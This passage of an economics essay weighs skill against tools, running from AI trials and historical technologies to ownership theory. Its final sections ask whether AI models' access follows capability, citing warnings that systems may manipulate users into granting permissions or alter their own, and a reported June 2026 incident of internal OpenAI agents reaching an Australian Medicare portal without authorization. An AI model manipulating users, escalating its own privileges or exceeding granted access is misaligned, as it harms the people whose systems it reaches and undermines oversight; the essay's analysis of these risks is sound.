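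Payoff judgment complements a tool when the tool raises the success rate, but makes the tool less valuable when it lowers the rate. Suppose an AI raises a doctor's rate of correct diagnoses from 70 to 85 percent. A doctor who knows how to treat 90 percent of the conditions will correctly treat 13.5 more patients in every hundred, and a doctor who can treat only 20 percent will correctly treat 3 more. But if doctors rely on the AI so much that their rate falls to 65 percent, the first will correctly treat 4.5 fewer patients and the second 1 fewer. The AI may still be worth having because it saves effort, but it is worth less to the doctor with better judgment.

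In the model, inequality can also fall and then rise as a tool improves. Across the four workers in the table, the standard deviation falls from 0.37 to 0.32 with the modest tool, because differences in skill matter less, and then rises to 0.50 with the strong tool, because differences in judgment matter more. Agrawal and colleagues' formula for the turning point allows negative effort, which is impossible, but the table shows that the pattern can occur without it. As a percentage of the average, however, the standard deviation falls throughout, so the answer depends on the scale, as it does with surgeons.

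Agrawal and colleagues suggest that computers have reached the later stage, in which inequality rises, while AI is still in the earlier one. That is possible, but the model would also fit if computers and AI replaced different skills. Deciding between these explanations would require following the same workers as their AI tools improve.

### How well the model fits the trials

Customer support and assigned writing mostly test implementation, because somebody else supplies the problem. A business owner has to decide what to ask an adviser and which suggestions to follow, so judgment matters more in the Kenyan trial. The model therefore predicts roughly who gained in each case. But Agrawal and colleagues knew these results when they built the model, and the trials didn't measure the abilities separately.

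A better test comes from a university debating competition, which Agrawal and colleagues describe. Roldán-Monés gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants, and judges scored several aspects of each debate. The tool helped weaker debaters make their arguments clearer, and it helped stronger debaters with credibility, rhetoric, refutation and the quality of their arguments. Agrawal and colleagues' own classification, which is plausible, treats clarity as mostly implementation and the rest as mostly judgment. If it is right, the tool substituted for skill in implementation and complemented skill in judgment.

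The METR trial is harder to explain. In the model, a tool cannot make workers worse off, because they know what it does and choose their effort accordingly. METR's developers were free to ignore the AI, but they used it on most tasks where it was allowed, and it slowed them down. They didn't know when it would help. The weaker Kenyan businesses may have had similar trouble telling good advice from bad. Knowing when to rely on a tool seems to be a separate skill, which the model assumes everyone has.

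Trials with fixed tasks also leave out most of the value of opportunity judgment. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they create with AI, because speed alone can be misleading when AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken too long to be worth making. A trial that only times tasks chosen in advance would miss the value of that dashboard.

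### When the AI is the worker

When an AI agent works alone, all three abilities belong to the agent, and people supply its tools. Agrawal and colleagues assume that such an agent has worse judgment than a person, because somebody has to specify its judgment in advance. They don't test this assumption, and it is doubtful for agents that revise their plans as they work. But they show why small differences in judgment can matter a lot. If one worker spots an opportunity 80 percent of the time and another 72 percent, the first makes 4 improvements on average and the second only about 2.6.

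Under this model, capability may also need more than one number. Suppose two AI models have the abilities in the second and third rows of the table. The one with better implementation skill leads by 1 to 0.75 without a tool, but the one with better opportunity judgment leads by 1.5 to 1.25 with the modest tool. No single capability score can rank them correctly in both cases, so a formula that combines one capability score with one affordance score would also fail.

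The coding benchmarks seem to count against this, since the better model rarely depended on the scaffold. But they give the agent an already identified problem, so they test opportunity judgment only within the search for a solution. Evaluators could measure the two abilities separately by giving each model a list of known faults to repair, then a similar project without the list, and running both tests with different sets of tools.

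## What writing, printing, electricity and computers did to productivity

Most trials of AI tools last weeks or months, and the people in them keep their old jobs, managers and routines. Writing, printing, electricity and computers have had much longer to change how people work. Researchers measured test scores for writing, city populations for printing, and output per worker for electricity and computers, so we can't rank the four by the size of their effects. But we can ask what else people needed to benefit from each one.

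### Writing and written numerals

The earliest known writing, from the Mesopotamian city of Uruk a little before 3000 BC, is mostly bookkeeping. Clerks pressed signs into clay to record grain, beer, livestock and labor. These records let an administrator track far more debts than anyone could remember. Nobody can measure the effect on productivity, because people without writing left no accounts to compare.

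Written numerals later helped people calculate as well as store numbers. The Romans wrote numbers down but generally did their sums by moving counters on a board. With the place-value numerals that reached Europe from India through the Arab world, people could calculate and record on the same sheet. To multiply 47 by 36, a clerk works out 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410, writes both down, and adds them to get 1,692. Because the intermediate results are on paper, the clerk needs to know only how to multiply single digits, carry and add, but the paper doesn't help someone who hasn't learned the method.

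Some scholars think writing also changed how people reason. In 1963 the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary scholar Ian Watt argued that writing had encouraged logic and skepticism in ancient Greece, because a reader can put two written claims side by side and notice that they conflict. Goody later argued that lists and tables had a similar effect, because they force people to sort things into definite categories. Critics such as Brian Street objected that Goody was crediting writing with the effects of the schools, religions and governments that used it.

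The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai people of Liberia to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. The Vai have had their own script since the nineteenth century, which they learn from friends and relatives and use mainly for letters and records. Other Vai learned to read Arabic by studying the Qur'an, or English at school. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Scribner and Cole reported that on most tests of sorting and logic, people who could read only the Vai script did no better than people who couldn't read at all. Schooling helped, mostly by making people better at explaining their answers.

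Literate Vai did better on tasks that resembled how they used the script. They were better at explaining a board game to someone who couldn't see it, which is a bit like writing a letter to a person far away. Students of the Qur'an were better at recalling a growing list of words in order, which resembles memorizing verses.

Goody replied that his claim was about what a society builds from writing over many generations, and that the Vai had no large body of scholarship in their script. This is reasonable, but it changes where we should look for the effect. If writing improves reasoning mainly through libraries, universities and long-running arguments in print, most of the gain lies in tools and organization, and testing individual readers would miss it.

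### Printing and the growth of cities

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press with movable type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two thirds. Economists had found no effect of printing on national productivity or income. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Dittmar (2011) looked at cities instead and identified 205 that had a press by 1500.

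Dittmar compared the population growth of cities with and without early presses, holding constant their country, size, access to rivers and the sea, universities, political status and protection of property. Between 1500 and 1600, printing cities grew 0.19 log points more than otherwise similar cities, which left them about 21 percent larger. In the century before 1500, their advantage was only 0.07 log points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so printers don't seem to have simply picked cities that were already growing fast.

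Printers could still have picked cities with good prospects, so Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz. The method of casting type was a trade secret, and most early printers had trained with Gutenberg's circle or with former apprentices, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press for reasons unrelated to their future growth. Using only the differences in adoption that distance predicts, Dittmar estimated that a press raised growth by 0.58 log points, or 78 percent. The margin of error is very wide, from almost no effect to about a tripling of the population. Distance from Mainz did not predict growth before 1500, which supports the method. Distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg had no significant effect either.

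Nearly all of the advantage went to ports. Among ports, an early press was associated with a population about four times as large by 1600 as it would otherwise have been, while among other cities the difference was small and could be due to chance. The comparison included only 16 ports with presses, so the fourfold figure is doubtful, but Dittmar has a plausible explanation for the pattern. Starting with the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, printers produced hundreds of textbooks and manuals that taught merchants to calculate interest, profit shares and exchange rates, and to keep double-entry accounts. Merchants in ports had more use for these skills than merchants inland, because cheap transport by water let them trade over long distances.

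Before 1500, a town without a printing press had much less access to books. Books were heavy and easily damaged by damp, and sending 21 of them from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

Dittmar measured population, which is only a rough guide to productivity. Deaths outnumbered births in the cities of the time, so cities grew by attracting migrants. Printing cities may have grown partly by drawing migrants away from other towns, in which case Europe as a whole gained less than the comparison suggests.

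### Why factories were slow to gain from electricity

In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard example of a technology that takes a long time to raise productivity. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, according to David's figures, repeated in Pethokoukis's *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023). By 1929 they supplied about 78 percent, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

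Devine describes how factories worked before electrification. A steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or even the factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts.

At first, owners replaced only the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one electric motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. Factories then moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines, and eventually to "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor.

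Once machines no longer depended on shafts, managers could arrange them in the order of the work. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain that materials could move straight through the factory instead of going back and forth. Buildings could be lighter and single-story, and workers could alter one department without stopping the others. A better layout could save much more than cheaper power could. Energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, while handling materials took more than 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill, according to older estimates cited by Damron (2025) in *Gains from factory electrification*.

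David thought the delay happened mainly because it was unprofitable to scrap factories that still worked well with shafts and belts. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new ones. For about three decades, American manufacturing output per unit of capital and labor grew less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5 percent a year, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

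Electrification accounted for only part of the growth in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, between a quarter and a half according to estimates that Damron cites. David and Wright point out that industrial wages, after inflation, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer.

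For his own evidence, Damron followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. When mills electrified, their output per worker rose by 10 percent relative to mills that didn't. Electrified mills also had more spindles and horsepower per worker, but productivity still rose by 9 percent after he accounted for these, so he concludes that most of the gain came from reorganizing the factory.

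Mills that ran entirely on electricity were also more productive than those that combined it with steam or water. This supports David's account, but the comparison is between different mills, and the better-run ones may have been quicker to electrify completely. In other industries, established factories gained less from electrifying than a comparison of all factories would suggest. Damron argues that this is because the full benefits often required a new building or a major redesign.

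Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, question whether redesign explains much of the delay. They compared energy-intensive industries with less energy-intensive ones in American cities between 1890 and 1940, both near hydroelectric plants and far from them. Within 70 kilometers of a plant, productivity in the energy-intensive industries was already growing faster by 1900. By 1920 it had risen about 10 percent more than in the less energy-intensive industries, after subtracting the same difference farther away.

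Factories near the plants also reorganized quickly. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, energy-intensive industries there used more capital per worker and had a wider variety of occupations. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, they found the same long delay as earlier researchers. Much of the national delay was thus due to a lack of access to cheap power. Factories still had to reorganize, but where power was cheap this seems to have taken about one decade rather than several.

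### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had spent heavily on computers since the 1970s, but productivity had grown more slowly than before. David wrote about the dynamo partly to explain this paradox. He noted that 1990 was about as long after the first microprocessor as 1900 was after the light bulb.

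Growth in American output per hour sped up soon afterward, from about 1.5 percent a year in the early 1990s to about 2.5 percent a year from 1995 to 1998. This seemed to support David's comparison, but one successful forecast is weak evidence, and growth slowed again in the mid-2000s.

Evidence from individual firms is more informative. In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1999) combined data on firms' computers with a survey of how the firms organized work. Firms with more computers tended to have self-managing teams, broader jobs and less centralized decision-making, and both the computers and this way of working were associated with more skilled employees. The researchers also estimated production functions and found that the combination was worth more than its parts. The version published in 2002 adds new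 products and services as another complement.

In a 1998 article, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt reported that firms with both computers and decentralized work were about 5 percent more productive than firms with neither. Firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off than if they had done nothing. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's theory of complementary practices. But well-managed firms may choose both computers and decentralized work, and be more productive for other reasons.

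Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found in *Americans Do IT Better* (2012) that workplaces in Britain used computers more productively after takeovers by American multinationals, but not after takeovers by other multinationals. Both groups of workplaces were in the same country and had the same computers available. The paper attributes the difference to how American firms manage people, particularly in hiring, firing and promotion.

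Reorganization also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. One year, ten of them stop their usual work to redesign the firm's procedures around new software, so output falls to 90 and measured productivity falls 10 percent. But the firm has also produced a better way of working, which the statistics don't count as output. The next year, all 100 do their usual work and produce 106 units. Measured productivity rises 18 percent, but part of that rise is a return on the earlier investment, which the statistics don't count as an input.

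Official figures understate productivity growth while firms are building up intangible assets, and overstate it when those assets produce returns. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named this pattern after the shape of its graph, which dips before it rises. They used stock market values to estimate how much investment the statistics had missed. If investors pay much more than an extra dollar for a firm with an extra dollar of software, the difference may reflect the training and new procedures that came with the software. It may also reflect monopoly profits or excessive optimism, so the estimates are rough.

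Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2018 working paper corrected US productivity for intangibles related to computers and software. The corrected level was 11.3 percent higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017, so the correction adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between those dates. The paper also found that AI had a small but growing effect on measured productivity.

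The J-curve is easy to misuse because a useless technology would also lower productivity at first. A firm that spends a year installing software has the same dip whether the software is good or bad. To tell the two cases apart, economists have to wait for productivity to rise or find direct evidence that the firm has built something of value.

### When a tool changes the user's skill

The discussion so far has assumed that skill stays fixed while tools change, but people who use a tool for years may gain or lose skill because of it. The worry about losing skill is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful because they will stop practicing their memory.

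In "Partners in Cognition" (1991), the education researchers Gavriel Salomon, David Perkins and Tamar Globerson distinguished the effects *with* a technology from the effects *of* it. An effect with a tool is the change in what people can do while they are using it. An effect of a tool is the change that remains after they put it away. If A is a person's skill beforehand, A′ is the skill after a period of use, and output depends on skill and tools as before, then

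effect with the tool = F(A, new tool) − F(A, old tool)

effect of the tool = F(A′, old tool) − F(A, old tool).

A tool can improve people's performance while they use it and worsen their performance without it. In a trial at a Turkish high school, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some students a chatbot based on GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics. These students scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems than students who practiced without AI, but 17 percent lower on a later exam that everyone took without AI. A third group practiced with a version that gave hints instead of answers. They scored 127 percent higher in practice than the students without AI, and about the same on the exam.

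Experts who use AI may lose skills. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues review a study of doctors who look for growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months afterward, they found them in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without the tool. The study wasn't an experiment, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the drop.

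In the constant-elasticity function, a tool can raise a worker's output while making the worker more dependent on it. At an elasticity of 0.5, an expert with skill 4 produces 1.6 with poor tools and 4 with good ones. If relying on the good tools halves the expert's skill, output with them is 2.67, which is still above 1.6. But if the expert then has to go back to the poor tools, output drops to 1.33. An employer who assumed that skill was still 4 would overestimate output with either set of tools.

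Other tools leave people more skilled. Children in several Asian countries learn arithmetic on an abacus, then practice with an imaginary one until they can add long columns of numbers without the beads. David Barner and colleagues randomly assigned 204 schoolchildren in India to three years of either abacus training or extra lessons in ordinary mathematics. The abacus group did better at arithmetic. If skill is whatever moves with the worker, the training had turned a tool into a skill by the third year.

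The training did not improve the children's working memory or other basic abilities. Cash and colleagues think people who use AI may similarly lose the particular skills they hand over but keep most of their general ability. They note that nobody yet knows whether this holds after decades of use, or for people who start in early childhood.

In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally got better at arithmetic on paper. The exception was fourth grade, where regular use seemed to hold back average students. Children at that age are still learning the basic procedures, so a calculator may replace practice they need.

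*Cognitive Crutch or Cattellian Catapult?* (2026) puts these possibilities into a model. A person spends a share x of their time with a technology using it to extend their own thinking, and the rest using it to avoid thinking. Extending raises reasoning ability at a rate a, and avoiding lowers it at a rate b, so the technology's direct effect is positive only if

x > b / (a + b).

If using technology to avoid thinking does twice as much harm as using it to extend thinking does good, people must spend more than two thirds of the time extending their thinking to benefit overall. The model predicts that people who use technology in different ways will grow further apart. But it has no measured values for a and b, and it assumes that the two kinds of use have opposite effects.

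Skill is easier to separate from tools in a particular version of a language model than in a person. Using a calculator doesn't change the model's weights, so an evaluator can take the calculator away and find the same skill as before. Only further training changes that skill, as when the model in the *Tool-to-Self* experiments apparently learned to do part of its visual tools' work. A test of one version may therefore not apply to the next.

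### Does AI have to wait for new factories?

There are good reasons to expect AI to pay off faster than electricity did, even though David's story suggests a slow payoff. A factory owner had to buy motors and often put up a new building, while a company can connect a model to its database in an afternoon. It took years to train enough engineers who understood unit drive, but a model may already be able to use a common program because its training data included the manuals and code. Once one team has found a good setup, the company can copy it for every other team.

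A model is less likely to know a company's private software or its unwritten customs. Becker would have called this knowledge specific skill. Somebody has to write it down or train the model on it, which takes time, although a model can help with the writing.

The larger obstacle is that most work involves several people. Suppose a company takes one day to draft a contract, then waits nine days for the legal department, the finance department and a director to check it. If AI drafts the contract instantly, the process still takes nine days instead of ten. The company is like a factory that attached an electric motor to its old shafts. To save more time, the company has to change who checks which contracts and decide who is responsible when a check fails.

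Surveys suggest that many firms were at this stage in 2024 and 2025. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect, such as software developers, teachers and accountants. Their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), reported that users of AI chatbots saved about 3 percent of their working time on average, and that the chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours. Workers benefited more when their employers encouraged them to use AI. The time saved is much less than in most trials, probably in part because the trials used tasks that suited AI.

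*Firm Data on AI* (2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, but more than 80 percent said it had not affected productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. Executives may not notice small changes, and a firm counts as a user even if only a few employees occasionally use a chatbot.

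American manufacturers' experience with AI has been closer to the J-curve. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues used Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 and found that firms became less productive at first when they adopted AI. Productivity fell the most at older firms, partly because they gave up some of their established management practices. Early adopters later grew faster than other firms. The firms mostly used AI for tasks such as inspecting products and predicting breakdowns, so the results may be different for language models.

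All these studies describe systems that are now out of date. Newer agents can do a whole task instead of one step, which removes some of the handoffs that slow a firm down. They also produce more work for people to check, so they could lengthen the remaining queues. Economists could find out which effect is stronger by comparing new firms with old ones that use the same models, as Damron's results for established factories can be compared with those for all factories. If new firms gain much more, the delay comes mainly from reorganization, and better models alone won't remove it.

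## Whether tools are granted to the worker or obtained by the worker

Skilled people often get better tools because they are skilled. The strongest surgeons mostly worked at the strongest hospitals, and a good photographer can earn enough to buy a better camera. Most arguments about skill and tools instead treat tools as something other people give the worker, as when Gilbreth chose his bricklayers' scaffold or the company in the customer support study decided which agents got the AI assistant. If skilled workers tend to get better tools, then knowing a worker's skill helps predict their tools, which strengthens the case for using one number for both.

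### The total effect of skill

When tools depend on skill, a little more skill raises output both directly and through the tools it attracts:

total effect of skill = marginal product of skill + (marginal product of tools × tools attracted per unit of skill).

Suppose output is A^0.5 T^0.5, where A is skill, T is tools, and both start at 1. If tools stay at 1, quadrupling skill doubles output. If tools grow in proportion to skill, quadrupling skill quadruples tools, so output quadruples. If each 1 percent of extra skill brings only 0.5 percent more tools, output rises by a factor of about 2.8.

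An economist who leaves tools out of the equation, as Mincer did for earnings, estimates the total effect of skill, including the part that comes from more skilled workers getting better tools. This estimate is right for predicting what a more skilled worker will produce once they have those tools, but too high for a worker who takes a course and returns to the same tools.

An employer who rents tools has good reason to keep them proportional to skill. Suppose a unit of tools rents for 0.5 units of output. The employer adds tools until their marginal product falls to 0.5. In the constant-elasticity function with equal weights, this happens when tools equal skill, at any finite elasticity. An expert with skill 4 therefore gets 4 units of tools and produces 4 units of output. With only 1 unit of tools, the same expert would produce 1.6 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.25 at an elasticity of 2,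 so the extra tools matter more when skill and tools are strong complements.

But the employer has to pay for those tools. At an elasticity of 1, raising the expert's tools from 1 to 4 adds 2 units of output but costs 1.5 in rent, for a net gain of 0.5. Someone who could get the same tools for free would gain the full 2 units.

### The right to exclude

Skill attracts tools only if the owners of the tools allow it. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, began with the fact that contracts can't cover everything. Suppose a publisher orders a set number of copies of a book and later wants more, but the contract doesn't mention a second print run. The printer decides whether to print more, because the printer owns the press. Grossman and Hart called the rights to make such decisions "residual rights of control" and defined ownership as having them.

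How workers are paid is a separate matter from who controls their tools. In the eighteenth century, much of shoemaking moved from workers' homes to factories, where workers used the owner's machines. Even if the owner paid by the piece in both cases, the factory gave the owner control over more of the equipment.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduced ownership of an asset to a single right, the right to exclude other people from it. The owner of a machine decides who may work on it. This also gives the owner some control over workers, because those who will need the machine next year have a reason to please whoever can keep them from using it.

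"Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm", by Hart and Moore, gives the example of a chef on a luxury yacht. The chef can learn a special cuisine at a cost of 100, and the meals will be worth 240 to a tycoon, the only possible customer. No other yachts sail nearby, so the skill is useless elsewhere. Nobody can write a detailed contract in advance, so everyone whose cooperation is necessary bargains afterward and gets an equal share. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to split the 240 with both the skipper and the tycoon, and would get only 80, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, another skipper could easily take over, so the chef splits the money only with the tycoon and gets 120, which makes learning worthwhile.

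Hart and Moore then suppose that the skipper can also learn something, by studying the history of the islands at a cost of 100, which makes the trip worth 240 more to the tycoon.

| Owner of the yacht | Chef's return | Skipper's return | Total gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipper | 80 (doesn't learn) | 120 (learns) | 140 |
| Chef | 120 (learns) | 80 (doesn't learn) | 140 |
| Tycoon | 120 (learns) | 120 (learns) | 280 |

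The best owner of the yacht is the tycoon, who learns nothing. The example also reverses cause and effect, because who controls the yacht determines which skills people acquire. So if we see skilled people with good tools, we can't conclude that they got the tools because of their skill. They may have acquired the skill because they expected to have the tools.

The theory depends on the fact that a firm can own a lathe but can only hire a machinist. According to *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* (1991), this is why people influence one another by controlling physical capital. A chef who quarrels with the owner of a yacht and loses access to its galley is as good a cook as before but serves no dinners. Skill and access stay separate as long as the owner can keep the chef out and the chef can't find another yacht.

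Skill and control can also separate over time. *Endogenous Firm Ownership in General Equilibrium* (Gans, 2025) models skilled managers who found firms and then sell them to outside investors. Investors are willing to pay more for ownership because they get nothing from the firm without it, while a manager who is hard to replace can bargain for a good share of the earnings without owning the firm. After the sale, the investor holds the right to withdraw the assets that the founder's skill brought together.

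Holmström (1998) objected in *The Firm as a Subeconomy* that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. This gap matters because an employee usually decides who may use a company's machine or database. An administrator who hands out passwords may be less careful with them than an owner would be.

### Power from access

Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that regulating access to a critical resource, meaning the ability to use it or work with it, can motivate people better than giving them ownership. As andrea explains in *El poder en la teoría de la firma* (2016), a Spanish summary of the paper, access gives people no new rights over the resource, but it lets them specialize in it and then threaten to withhold their skill. Unlike owners, they gain power only if they learn to use the resource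 well.

In Rajan and Zingales's example, a tanner controls the only sewing machine and decides how many shoemakers may use it. If the shoemakers would all learn the same job, the tanner should admit only one, because two would compete for the same work and neither would have much reason to learn it. If one can specialize in shoes with laces and the other in slip-ons, the tanner may get more total skill by admitting both. If one would sew soles and the other uppers, either could stop production by leaving, so the tanner should again admit only one.

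Sometimes the critical resource is a person. Rajan and Zingales give an example in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*. Institutional investors tried to discipline the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi by cutting the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, and many key executives and some important clients followed. They had become used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him. The investors' power to exclude Saatchi from the agency's offices was of little use to them.

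Rajan and Zingales also argue that easier financing has weakened the owners of ordinary equipment, because managers who can raise money can leave and buy similar machines. They cite Amar Bhide's finding that 71 percent of the firms on a list of 500 young, fast-growing companies were founded by people who exploited an opportunity from a previous employer. How closely tools follow skill therefore depends on the market for tools. A good machinist may be able to get a loan for a lathe, but particle physicists, however good, can't borrow enough to buy an accelerator and have to apply to the people who run one.

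Financiers also want some control in return for their money. Rajan (2012) argued that an entrepreneur has to make the firm's human capital, including her own, replaceable so that outside financiers gain enough control to get repaid. On this account, skilled people can get expensive tools, but partly by giving up the power that came from being irreplaceable.

### Do permissions follow an AI model's capability?

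A company can own a model's weights, copy them and delete them, but nobody can own a chef's skill. The developer can also train the model without promising it a share of the 240. In this respect, owners have a stronger position with AI than with people. But developers usually don't own the hospital records, bank accounts and factories that would make a model more useful, so other people decide whether to give it access.

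Those people are likely to give better models more access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* expects growing economic and strategic pressure to use more advanced systems in high-stakes settings, with broader affordances and permissions. An employer who gives better tools to an expert is responding to the same incentive. To resist this pressure, the playbook recommends "least privilege", the established computer security principle of giving a system only the permissions its task requires. A deployer following it sets access by the task rather than by the model's ability, so a model that corrects spelling would get the same access however capable it was.

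The playbook also warns that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions. Permissions would then depend on capability, even though a person had approved every one. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* counts an agent's ability to alter its own permissions as a capability. If an agent has that ability, the permissions someone gave it are only its initial ones.

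*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, a forum post, argues more generally that intelligence shows itself in gaining access that nobody meant to give. In computer security, privilege escalation means getting more rights on a system than its administrator granted. The post contrasts intelligence with "keyholder" power, which comes from having made the world "full of locks to which you are the key." A billionaire has this power because banks and companies respond to the billionaire's passwords, signature and identity documents.

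In June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating internally gained unauthorized access to Australian government websites, including a Medicare data portal, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). So a list of the permissions people have granted can understate what an agent can reach. But one incident isn't enough to estimate how quickly access grows with capability, especially since the model ran without the same safeguards as OpenAI's public products.

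The counterargument is that nobody can obtain keys, money or legal authority by reasoning alone. A random password or key has no pattern to work out, so a cleverer computer would be no better at guessing it. At a trillion guesses a second, finding a random 128-bit key would take about five billion billion years on average. An AI system might write a flawless court order, but the order has no legal force until a judge signs it. Money has to come from somebody who pays, lends or gives it.

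This is right about the keys themselves, but the people who hold them make mistakes. A forged court order has no legal authority, but it can still have an effect if a clerk acts on it. An AI system could also earn money honestly, by doing useful work for paying customers. So the strength of the counterargument depends on how carefully people check who is asking, and on what they let AI systems earn and keep.

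The post also gives reasons to doubt that intelligence alone brings much power. The most politically powerful people are not the smartest, and its author isn't sure that any individual has ever gained a great deal of power quickly. Gaining assets is also much easier for people who already have some. Suppose a clever newcomer starts with assets of 1 and earns 10 percent a year, while an established rival starts with 100 and earns 5 percent. The newcomer needs about 99 years to catch up. If the newcomer's assets doubled every year instead, it would take a little over seven years.

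All of this evidence comes from people, so, like Chollet's, it is weak evidence about a far more capable mind. The post accepts that a sufficiently superior system could make a sudden jump in power, although this may become harder as people secure more of the world. In the conversation with Baumann, Gloor similarly predicted that a superintelligence might have an even easier time in a hundred years than now if nobody had protected the tools from it.

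A commenter on the post mentions a design for such locks called capability-based security, in which programs hold digital keys that they can share but can't forge. The field calls these keys "capabilities", although here they would count as affordances.

### A small effect that grows

Access could be nearly independent of capability in weak models and depend heavily on it in strong ones. Suppose people grant every model 1 unit of tools, and each model also obtains additional units equal to 1 percent of its capability. Output is again A^0.5 T^0.5.

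| Capability | Tools, granted and obtained | Output | Output with granted tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.005 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 14.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 1,005 | 100 |

Evaluators who tested only the weakest model would find that its permissions almost completely determined its access. If they assumed the same of the strongest model, they would underestimate its output by a factor of ten. The 1 percent figure is invented, and the true figure may be zero for a well-protected tool or much higher for a poorly protected one.

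Evaluators could estimate the figure by giving weak and strong models the same permissions in a simulated company and recording what access each has at the end. They would have to repeat the test as models improved, and a result for one kind of tool might not apply to another.

### When one number is accurate enough

A joint quantity becomes more accurate the more closely tools follow skill. If tools always equal skill, a danger threshold is a single level of capability rather than a curve. In the earlier example, where the regulator wanted to keep output below 2, every model would reach the limit at a capability of 2, whatever the elasticity. If tools end up at only a quarter of skill, a model reaches the limit at a capability of 5 when the elasticity is 0.5 and at 4 when it is 1. The regulator could still use capability alone, but would first have to work out how tools respond to it.

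Tools also take time to catch up with capability. Today an AI model has only the permissions companies have granted it, though over the next several years they may connect it to everything it can profitably use. Someone forecasting the economic effects of AI in 2035 can reasonably assume that tools will follow capability. A hospital deciding whether to connect a model to its patient records next week can't, because its decision determines what tools the model has.

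A single score for capability and access misleads when somebody can change a model's access without changing the model. If an administrator revokes an agent's password, the score falls, and people who read it as a measure of ability may conclude that the model has become weaker. They would then underestimate what the agent could do if it got the password back. The opposite error is to infer skill from power. An heir with ordinary abilities can have a great deal of power because the bank honors the heir's signature, and a company can give a mediocre model control of an important system.

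Measuring capability and affordances separately can still mislead if the measure of affordances lists only what people have approved. When a model can obtain tools for itself, the developer has to find out what access it actually has.
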